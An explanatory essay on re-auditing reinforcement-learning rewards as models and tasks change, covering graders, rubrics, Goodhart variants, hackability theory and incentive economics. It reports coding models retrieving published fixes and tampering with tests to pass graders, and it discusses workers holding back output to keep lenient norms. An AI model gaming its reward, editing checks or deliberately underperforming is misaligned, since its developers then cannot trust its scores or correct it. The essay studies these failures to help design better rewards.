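# Re-auditing rewards and training objectives as AI systems and their tasks change

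## What a reward specification is and how it goes out of date

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models first used it widely to make models follow human preferences, and later to make them better at mathematics, programming and office work. Designers create a reward with a particular model and set of tasks in mind, but training then changes the model, and developers change the tasks. The original reward may no longer work after these changes, and developers need to re-examine it to find out.

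### A coding assistant in training

The developers of a coding assistant, a language model that repairs faulty software, might give it a copy of a software project with a bug, a written description of the bug, and tools for reading files and running commands. When the assistant finishes, a grader runs the project's unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code does what it should. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a teaching version of such a grader, about 25 lines long, that copies the assistant's code and the tests into a temporary folder, runs them, and returns 0 if they fail or take longer than three seconds.

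Developers produce these tasks in bulk. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, describes one method in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team's software takes a fix from the code-sharing site GitHub, separates it from its accompanying tests, and restores the project to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the fixed one.

The model being trained is called the policy. A policy is a rule that turns situations into actions, and here it turns a bug description into probabilities for everything the assistant might write. A training environment consists of the task, the setting in which the assistant works, and the grader. Some people use the term differently. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, use "environment" only for the setting and count the grader as part of the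 task. The task distribution is the mix of tasks, which here means how many bugs there are in each programming language and how many are easy or hard.

With $x$ for a task, $y$ for an attempt, $\mu$ for the task distribution, $\pi$ for the policy and $r$ for the reward, training tries to raise the average reward, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) sets it out:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

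Developers often form the training objective by subtracting a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, from the average reward. The penalty grows as the policy's answers become less like those of a reference model, usually the one training began from. A larger $\beta$ penalizes the same difference more heavily.

Suppose that in one training step the assistant makes eight attempts to fix the same bug and three pass the tests, so the average reward is 0.375. Group-relative training, a widely used method, compares attempts at the same task, so each passing attempt is 0.625 above the average and each failing one is 0.375 below it. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less probable. Because the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, the algorithm reinforces careful diagnosis, a lucky guess and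 a trick equally.

The attempts are on-policy, meaning that the current model produced them, so each update also changes the answers the grader will score next. Of the three terms in the formula, the policy changes at every step, the task distribution changes whenever developers add or drop tasks, and the reward changes only when somebody revises it.

### Where the score comes from

The developers want software that works and that other programmers find acceptable. Nobody can compute this true objective, so the developers use a proxy reward, a score they can measure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) spells out the premise behind this choice, which is that raising a good proxy also raises the true objective.

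A reward computed from a mechanical check, such as unit tests, is called a verifiable reward. It is easy to compute and repeat, but it needs a known answer or an exact requirement, which much useful work lacks. Even in programming, it captures only part of what matters. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some are "nicer" because they make better engineering trade-offs. Tests also check only the finished project, so they don't show how the assistant produced it.

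Where no such check exists, developers can train a second model to do the scoring. People compare pairs of answers, and this reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, which then serves as the reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the usual training formula constrains only the difference between the two scores. A reward model can therefore rank answers to one question well while its absolute scores mean little. The reward model also leaves out anything the compared answers did not reveal, and the Qwen Team adds that it reduces very diverse users to one static approximation.

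A rubric is a written list of criteria that a grading model applies to each answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to medical and scientific questions, where matching an answer to a key isn't enough to judge it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each criterion has a weight, positive for a desired property and negative for an undesired one, and the grading model answers yes or no to each. Ignoring minus signs, the reward is the weight of the desired properties present and the undesired ones absent, divided by the total weight. For example, the coding assistant's rubric might give 3 to "fixes the reported bug", 1 to "explains the change" and −2 to "edits the test files". An attempt that fixes the bug without explanation and leaves the tests alone earns (3 + 2)/6, or 0.83. An attempt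 that fixes the bug, explains the change and edits the tests earns 4/6, or 0.67. Anything the rubric omits, such as slow code, doesn't affect the reward. If a model wrote the rubric from memory, its gaps also depend on what that model knows, as *DR Tulu* (2025) observes of rubrics for long research answers.

The reward specification is everything that determines the score: criteria, graders, tests, weights and the rules that combine them. The combining rules are easy to overlook. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that contains invented statistics. If the grader combines all the criteria into one continuous score, adding a criterion for factual grounding may still leave the answer with a high score, whereas a separate deduction for the fault can lower it. Both specifications are meant to reward factual grounding, but they lead to different training.

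### Errors from the start and errors that arrive later

Some rewards are wrong from the start. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded solutions from a coding model's training set and found that 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. Tests can also reject correct solutions. The Qwen Team found tests whose expected output contained a typing error, so a correct solution could fail. A careful person with the task and the tests can find such errors before training begins.

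A reward can also become inaccurate partway through training. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the reward was a learned model's prediction of how well a research proposal would turn out when run. When the researchers left that model unchanged, the gap between predicted and real reward rose sharply after training step 64 and reached about 2.0 at step 96, so a check in the early steps would have missed most of the error. In a parallel run, they recalibrated the model on results from the current policy, and the gap at step 96 was 0.85.

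The boundary is less sharp than this pair of cases suggests. If the coding assistant's environment has an open internet connection, it is there from the beginning, and a suspicious tester might close it. But the connection produces no wrong scores until a later policy can find a published fix and copy it. In practice, the dividing line is whether the first policy's answers to the first set of tasks would have exposed the fault.

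### Three ways a reward goes out of date

Li and colleagues sort the failures that appear during training by the property the reward has lost: validity, coverage or informativeness.

A reward is valid when it favours the intended behaviour. It stops being valid when the policy becomes able to exploit a flaw that was previously out of its reach. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require. Overoptimisation means training past the point where raising a proxy still improves the true objective. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it is optimised. The Qwen Team had tried to block the obvious ways for its coding model to cheat. It deleted later changes from each project's history, since they might reveal the fix, and cut network access where a task did not need it. The model still retrieved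 some form of the published solution in 4.32% of attempts, and 72.3% of those attempts passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47.3% of the time. This comparison cannot prove that retrieval caused the passes, and the overall correlation is weak (0.054). Better evidence comes from training without monitoring, where the pass rate could keep rising while the share of bugs solved without a suspicious shortcut fell sharply towards the end.

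Coverage means that the reward takes in the behaviour the policy now shows. New tasks or new users can break it without any exploit at all, because developers then apply the reward where nobody has tested it. Say the assistant's users stop asking for bug fixes and start asking for web pages. Code for a page can run without an error and still have a menu that never opens, and a test that only runs the code passes it. The Qwen Team argues that training practice makes such gaps likely, since researchers rewrite tasks to suit their graders and drop those that resist automatic scoring. Reward models have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues report an experiment in which a reward model judged correctly 72.3% of the time on familiar material, 70.3% after translation of the questions into other languages, and 65.7% after the experimenters replaced some words in the answers with random ones. In other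 work they review, a model that scored steps of mathematical reasoning carried over tolerably to physics and chemistry and did much worse in psychology and history. These are shifts that experimenters made on purpose, so they establish that unfamiliar material hurts, and say little about how fast real use drifts. Coverage can also fail on old tasks when the policy starts giving answers of a new kind. (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for how many of the relevant aspects of quality a rubric includes.)

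Informativeness means that the reward still separates better answers from worse. A reward can lose it simply because the assistant gets better at the task. If the assistant solves a bug half the time, and its attempts are independent, eight attempts all get the same score less than 1% of the time. At a success rate of 95%, that happens about two-thirds of the time, and a group with identical scores gives the algorithm nothing to compare. A task that nobody solves has the same problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested discarding a task once its success rate reaches around 70%. With rubrics, the loss can be partial. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, call a criterion saturated when every sampled answer gets full credit for it. The criterion then adds the same amount to every score and no longer helps distinguish the answers,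 though other criteria may still do so.

A saturated criterion may still be valid, so informativeness needs a separate check. *EvoRubric* (2026) points out that a valid criterion can become uninformative once all answers meet it, and that a criterion that separates answers well can rest on an unjustified requirement. If the coding assistant's tests are valid but saturated, the assistant may stop improving, with code that passes every test but stays clumsy because the scores no longer favour anything better.

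### What a re-audit adds to a check before training

A re-audit is a repeated check of whether a reward still works for the current policy and task distribution, followed by repair where it does not. The more familiar practice is to inspect the grader once. For example, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends that developers fuzz their mechanical checks before training, which means feeding them many unusual inputs to see what they wrongly accept. This is worth doing and can expose some flaws that no current policy has found, but the tester has to guess what a later policy will write and what later users will ask. At a re-audit, the tester can examine the actual answers.

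How often to repeat the check is a design choice. Li and colleagues re-examine the reward every five training steps. Liu and colleagues describe a slower cycle of fresh data, new human labels, retraining and validation, which they treat as an ongoing part of using reward models. In either case, someone has to diagnose the problem before changing anything, because one symptom can have several causes. For example, better criteria will separate scores that bunch together only if the criteria were the cause. Li and colleagues note that the criteria may be too general to catch the differences between answers, but that the scoring method may instead be squeezing different answers into nearly the same mark.

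Repairs can fail too. In the audit of coding environments, language models wrote additional tests to block wrong solutions, but 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution. If the auditors had used them unchecked, the environments would have gone from accepting wrong solutions to rejecting correct ones.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as a policy's capability grows. One developer's work with coding models is limited evidence for such a broad claim, which also combines two questions that need different evidence. The first is how much damage an unrevised reward does. This has to be measured against the true objective, or the best available proxy for it, because the reward's own scores are not enough to determine it. The second is whether revising the reward helps, after accounting for the resources spent on reviews, the errors that revisions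 introduce, and the possibility that a better initial reward would have worked as well.

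## The theory of proxy rewards under stronger optimisation

Mathematical models can partly answer how much damage an unrevised reward does. They show what happens to the true objective as an algorithm pushes an imperfect proxy for it higher. These models are small and idealised, so they cannot predict how far a particular coding assistant will go wrong. But they give conditions under which a fixed reward stays safe, and they show what someone must know to revise one.

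### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart first stated Goodhart's law in a paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant appears whenever the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. A selector who knows how weak the correlation is can allow for that. The extremal variant is harder to correct, because optimisation reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose that among bug fixes written by human programmers, shorter ones tend to be better, so the developers of a coding assistant reward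 brevity. A policy skilled enough to write the shortest code that passes the tests may produce code that no programmer can read.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the other two variants. In the causal variant, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy may not advance the goal. For instance, well-maintained software might have many comments, but adding comments to faulty software does not repair it. In the adversarial variant, somebody deliberately games the proxy.

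Of the four variants, the extremal one is the most relevant to growing capability. Developers can estimate regressional error from answers they already have, but extremal error occurs in answers that no earlier policy produced. *Embedded Agency* similarly points out that behaviour can change sharply and with little warning as a system is scaled up. Manheim and Garrabrant add that Goodhart effects matter in proportion to the power used to optimise the proxy, so a reward that worked well for a weak model may fail for a strong one.

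### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that would be safe however hard an algorithm pushed them. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

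A proxy and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains a pair, $\pi'$ and $\pi$, for which switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and a switch that raises the proxy never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with each clean room worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would rather have the two clean rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. Any increase in that proxy is then worth at least 1 to the owner, and the owner loses at most 1 if the robot neglects the kitchen.

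The proxy is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The main theorem generalises this. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which means that it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that one's. Two rewards can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that average reward is linear in a policy's visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each reward is therefore a direction in the space of visit counts. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in the visit counts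 increases one reward and decreases the other, and an open set contains policies that differ by such a change. The result still holds if only policies with nearly the best score are considered, or only policies that are almost deterministic, since both sets contain open sets.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A language model with a length limit can meet both conditions if the state is all the text so far. It is more doubtful that the model meets the condition on the policy set, because a network with a fixed number of weights can represent only a small subset of all possible policies, and that subset need not contain an open set. For infinite policy sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues found one example that allows a useful unhackable proxy and one that does not. They also proved that such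 a proxy exists for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts.

The definition is also strict. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would reach them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict test that starts from a base policy, such as the model before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and it counts as hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

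### Why true reward rises and then falls

Optimising a hackable proxy may still increase the true reward for a while. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using the same space of visit counts. All possible policies fill a region with flat faces in this space, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how wrong the proxy is. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

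A hiker wants to go north, but the compass is off by 45 degrees and leads north-east. In open country, every step still takes the hiker further north. Then the hiker reaches a wall running east-south-east. Walking along it is the best remaining move by the compass, because it makes some progress north-east, but each step now takes the hiker further south. Training works in roughly this way. Inside the region, following any proxy less than 90 degrees off also raises the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it can keep raising the proxy only by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward. A proxy can therefore start to do harm even though its error hasn't changed, just as the compass is still off by 45 degrees at the wall.

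Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew a true reward at random, built proxies at increasing distances from it, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 combinations, the true reward peaked and then fell. More distant proxies tended to produce larger falls and earlier peaks. The results show that a wrong proxy often causes no fall. Because the worlds were tiny and the proxy errors random, the results can't be used to estimate how often a fall occurs in language models, although other experiments have measured the same rise and fall there.

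The geometry leads to a stopping rule. Let $\theta$ be an upper bound on the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward, let $\pi_i$ be the policies that training passes through, and let $\eta^{\pi_i}$ be their visit counts. Training should stop at the first $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert M_\tau R_1\rVert .$$

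The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour. On the right, $M_\tau R_1$ is the part of the proxy that can distinguish between policies, and its length is the largest gain per unit that any change could bring. For the hiker, that largest gain is 1 and the threshold is $\sin 45°$, or 0.71. The hiker gains 1 per unit in open country but only 0.38 at the wall, which is below the threshold, so the hiker stops on reaching it.

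Stopping can also be a mistake. If the hiker had wanted to go east, which is also within 45 degrees of the compass bearing, following the wall would have taken them the right way. The rule can stop too early because it guards against every true reward that the bound allows. It prevented the fall in all the experiments but gave up, on average, between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the kind of world. Since only about a fifth of the combinations had a fall to prevent, the rule suits cases where a fall would be serious. It also fails if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating that angle with an expensive but trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgement.

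An appendix to their paper adapts the rule so that, when it would stop training, the algorithm instead requests a better proxy with a tighter error bound and then continues. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward if the bounds shrink towards zero. The proof assumes that a better proxy is always available, but supplying one is a large part of what a real re-audit would have to do.

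### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxy rewards that omit some of what a person values. In its model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only $J$ of them, with $J<L$. Resources are limited, so the state $s$ must satisfy $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ also has a floor $b_i$. The robot changes the world step by step to maximise the proxy.

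In an example of the model, the designers of a site that recommends content reward advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but leave out content diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose to reward.

If the robot's changes settle at some final state, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could still reduce that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This can cancel the early gains. Suppose the true value is $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$, the proxy is $\sqrt a$, and $a+b$ can be at most 100. The world starts at $a=10$, $b=50$, with 40 units unused.

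| $a$ | $b$ | Proxy $\sqrt a$ | True value $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The robot first adds the unused units to $a$, which raises value to 14.1 without reducing $b$. After that, it has to take each additional unit of $a$ from $b$. Between (90, 10) and (100, 0), the proxy rises by 0.5 while value falls by 2.6, and the final state is worse than the starting one.

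The proxy never falls during training, so the training score would show only slower progress. Comparing value with its starting level would not reveal the problem in time either, because value stays above 10.2 until $b$ is almost zero. At (90, 10), for example, the robot passes the test in *Correlated Proxies* of doing no worse than the base policy, although value has already fallen 1.5 from its peak. A developer would need to compare value with earlier stages of training to see that fall.

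Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which endless optimisation of any incomplete proxy eventually pushes value below any chosen level. First, for any level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Second, some attribute the proxy omits must have a low enough minimum. The first condition holds, roughly, if each attribute brings less and less value per unit of resource as it grows.

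In the example, $b$ cannot fall below 0, so value cannot end below 10. Damage can be unlimited only if an omitted attribute can keep getting worse, as a debt can.

### When a fixed proxy stays safe

The compactness condition rules out some ordinary cases. Suppose the true value were $a+b$ rather than the sum of square roots. Optimising the proxy $a$ would still move the world from (10, 50) to (100, 0), but value would rise from 60 to 100, because a unit of $a$ is worth as much as a unit of $b$. An incomplete proxy can be harmless when the things it includes can replace the things it leaves out at a constant rate.

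Optimising the proxy is also safe if the robot cannot change what the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the omitted attributes stay constant, and the proxy values the remaining ones correctly, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in value. With $b$ held at 50, the robot in the example goes to (50, 50) and stays there. Making the test files read-only protects one item in this way for a coding assistant, but its developers would need the same protection for everything they forgot to include in the proxy.

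Another possibility is to limit the optimisation itself. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the papers by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and by Karwowski and colleagues with work on this approach. In practice, a penalty for moving far from a reference model limits optimisation, but choosing its strength raises the same problem as choosing $\theta$, because the right strength depends on how wrong the proxy is.

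The harm from excess optimisation also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that a long tail makes harm more likely. When the tail is long, answers that score far above their worth are rare but not vanishingly rare, so strong selection for high scores picks them out. A modest sample of answers contains few such cases, so it is hard to establish in advance that a fixed proxy is safe.

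### What the reviser has to know

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also allow the person to intervene. At regular intervals she sees the state of the world and may keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. With no further assumptions, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the robot off immediately. Otherwise, before her first review, it might destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy.

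They therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in the proxy. The person can then use each attribute's sensitivity,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

where $U$ is the true value. This is the extra value she gets from attribute $i$ per unit of resource at the current state. If she puts the $J$ most sensitive attributes into the proxy, then within some neighbourhood of that state any rise in the proxy is also a rise in value. She reviews before the robot leaves the neighbourhood, chooses again, and repeats. The guarantee lasts until the $J+1$ most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

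At (10, 50) in the example, the sensitivity of $a$ is 0.16 and that of $b$ is 0.07, so a proxy that counts only $a$ is the right choice. At (50, 50) both are 0.07, and the guarantee no longer holds. If the person now adds $b$, the proxy becomes the true value, $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$. Its maximum under the constraint is at (50, 50), so the robot stays where it is. Replacing $a$ with $b$ would be a mistake, because the robot would move to (0, 100) and value would fall back to 10. If the proxy can include only one attribute, the person should switch the robot off. A late revision can still work if the trade is reversible. For example, adding $b$ at (90, 10) moves 40 units back from $a$ to $b$ and restores value to 14.1.

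This result supports revising the proxy, but the conditions are demanding. The reviser must know the current worth of every attribute, including those outside the proxy. She must also review often enough to keep up with the changes the robot makes to the world, and the robot must not interfere with her ability to change the proxy. The first condition is easiest to meet when the designers left an attribute out for lack of room. If they left it out because they could not measure it or had never thought of it, scheduled revisions will not add it until somebody discovers from the policy's behaviour that $b$ exists and is shrinking.

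Other work gives a weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy repaired by its method is not hackable in the base-policy sense, so optimising it yields a true reward no lower than the reference policy's. In the example, this would guarantee a true reward of at least 10.2, although 14.1 is achievable.

### Reading a reward as evidence of intent

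Someone revising a reward may also learn from the old one if they know what it was for. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward where there is only dirt, grass and the target. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward does not penalise, and may drive through it if it simply maximises the written reward.

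Inverse reward design treats the written reward as an observation about what Alice wanted. It assumes that she was likely to choose a reward if it led to good behaviour, by her real standards, in the environment she had in mind. With $\tilde w$ for the weights she wrote, $w^*$ for the weights she meant and $\tilde M$ for her training environment, the assumption is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb E[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)]\big).$$

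Here $\xi$ is a path the robot might take, $\phi(\xi)$ lists the path's features, such as time spent on grass, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate $w^*$. A reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour in a place without lava, so Alice's choice of reward is no evidence for one over the other. The robot remains uncertain about lava and goes around it if it plans for the worst plausible reward.

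Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps that had no lava in training and 5% lava cells in testing. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw sensor numbers per cell. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. Robots that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier could label a lava cell as a target. The inference relied on plans made on the sorted terrain, and it was harder to find a weighted sum of the sensor numbers that matched those plans.

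Worst-case planning avoids anything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note. The method also works only if the candidate rewards include something close to the true one. Its candidates are weighted sums of features, and its model of Alice's mistakes leaves out systematic bias. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be important to ask the designer follow-up questions where the inference is uncertain. Used this way, the method would help identify what a review should examine.

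By the same reasoning, the coding assistant's unit tests for bug fixes provide evidence about bug fixes but almost none about whether a web page's menu opens. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several rewards, each written for a different environment, and combines them into one that fits them all. Old versions of a reward can therefore help developers revise it, provided they recorded which tasks each version was for.

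### Revision as part of the agreement

Economists face a similar problem with contracts, which rarely specify what should happen in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies their work on such contracts to AI rewards. It argues that perfect specification is routinely impossible, and that researchers should design for a lasting gap between what the reward encourages and what people want.

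The most familiar reason for an incomplete contract is that a complete one would be too costly or impossible to write. But people also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. They may plan to renegotiate once they do, or they may rely on a third party, such as a court, to fill the gap with better information than they had at the start. Before training began, a developer taking the first approach would schedule reviews of the reward. Under the second approach, the developer would name someone to decide, when a new kind of answer appears, what the reward should have covered.

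The comparison gives a reason to treat revising a reward as a normal part of using it, though it does not show that any particular revision will help. Both arrangements depend on the later decision-maker being better informed. In the two-attribute example, a scheduled review at (50, 50) helps only if the reviewer has learned about $b$ by then.

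## The theory of effort on easy tasks and of revising norms

Economists have also studied how people behave under a contract that leaves something out. Some of their models keep the contract fixed and predict where a worker's effort goes. Others let the employer revise the contract and predict how a worker who expects the revision will behave.

### Pay for one task and effort on another

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

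In the model, a worker chooses how much effort $t_i$ to put into each of several tasks, at a total personal cost $C(t)$. The employer gains a benefit $B(t)$ from these efforts but sees only a measurement of each, equal to the effort plus a random error. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate $\alpha_i$ for each measured unit of task $i$. A task that nobody can measure has an infinitely large error in the model, and the best rate for it is zero.

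The worker adds effort to each task until the cost of a little more equals the pay for it, so $\alpha_i=\partial C/\partial t_i$. The pay for one task can therefore affect effort on another. If an hour of drilling leaves the teacher with less energy for discussion, the two are substitutes, and a higher pay rate for drilling reduces effort on discussion.

Now let drilling be task 1, which the school can measure, and creative thinking be task 2, which it cannot. The best rate for drilling is

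$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, and the double subscripts on $C$ mark its second derivatives. The denominator reflects that the rate should be lower when the error variance $\sigma_1^2$ or the worker's aversion to risk $r$ is higher, because a noisy measurement makes pay depend partly on chance. In the numerator, $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the effort on creative thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of drilling.

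Suppose an extra hour of drilling is worth 10, an extra hour on creative thinking is worth 8, and each hour of drilling displaces half an hour of creative thinking. If the school measures drilling perfectly, the best reward rate for it is 10 − 4, or 6. If creative thinking were worth 25 an hour, the formula would give −2.5, so the school should not reward drilling at all, although drilling is useful and the school measures it perfectly. If teaching basic skills instead makes creative thinking easier to teach, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best rate rises above 10.

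### The case for weaker incentives

Holmstrom and Milgrom get a starker result when they assume that a worker can divide a single pool of attention freely, and that people will do some work without any incentive because they enjoy working up to a point. In their example, a contractor is remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor gives those no attention.

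On a fixed wage, the contractor works the hours they are willing to work and does not mind how those hours are divided, so the owner can ask for a sensible division. Even a small bonus for punctuality makes the contractor put all their attention into finishing on time, which leaves the job worthless. A penalty for punctuality is no better, because the contractor then stops caring about the schedule and works less overall. The fixed wage is therefore the best of these contracts, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

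This result depends on the contractor being willing to work some hours without a bonus. Otherwise, the owner would get nothing for a fixed wage. More generally, the harder it is to measure a worker's other duties, the weaker the incentive on the measured task should be. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why strong incentives are rare inside companies. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees running almost identical restaurants kept at least 90% of sales. Franchisees own the business, so they already have a reason to protect its long-term value, which is hard to measure.

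Besides weakening the incentive, an employer can restrict the activities that compete for a worker's attention. It can also divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks, under strong incentives, and another does the rest.

### Two jobs and an outdated norm

Workers can put effort into the wrong tasks even when their employer measures all the output correctly. Many factories have paid workers by a norm, a standard time for each job. For example, a worker might make two parts, A and B. Every finished product needs one of each, so the two jobs are equally valuable to the factory. Each job has a norm of 60 minutes and pays 10 a unit. In a six-hour shift the worker makes three of each part and earns 60.

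A new method then cuts the time for A to 30 minutes, but the factory doesn't change the norm. An hour on A now pays 20, while an hour on B still pays 10. A worker who responds only to pay makes twelve A parts and no B parts and earns 120, and the factory has no finished products.

Resetting A's norm to 30 minutes lowers its price to 5 a unit, so both jobs again pay 10 an hour. Like the contractor on a fixed wage, the worker is now indifferent between the jobs. Equal pay therefore doesn't balance output by itself, but the factory can now ask for equal numbers of each unit. The worker then makes four of each in a shift and earns 60.

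The ratio between the two hourly rates caused the trouble, so doubling the price of B would also have worked, at twice the wage bill. The trouble also depended on the factory needing the parts in pairs. If it could sell any number of either part at the same price, it would want workers to shift effort to A, because an hour spent on A produces twice as much. A task that has become easier therefore needs a new norm only if the old one now steers effort away from what the employer wants.

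### Holding back to keep the norm

After the reset, the worker earns for four pairs what three used to pay. A worker who foresees this has a reason to hide how quickly the new method works. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes the use of current performance to set future targets as almost universal in economic planning. An enterprise has to weigh a higher reward now against a more ambitious target later. The resulting underproduction is called the ratchet effect. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, say that managers in planned economies had long recognised it.

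Suppose the worker now makes only A, and the norm is still 60 minutes. After one period, the factory will cut the norm to 30 minutes if the worker has been taking less than 45 minutes a unit, and otherwise keep it at 60. At full speed, the worker earns 20 an hour in the first period and 10 an hour afterwards. By slowing to 45 minutes a unit, the worker keeps the old norm and earns 13.3 an hour throughout.

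| Periods in the job | Hourly wages added up, full speed | Hourly wages added up, holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 26.7 |
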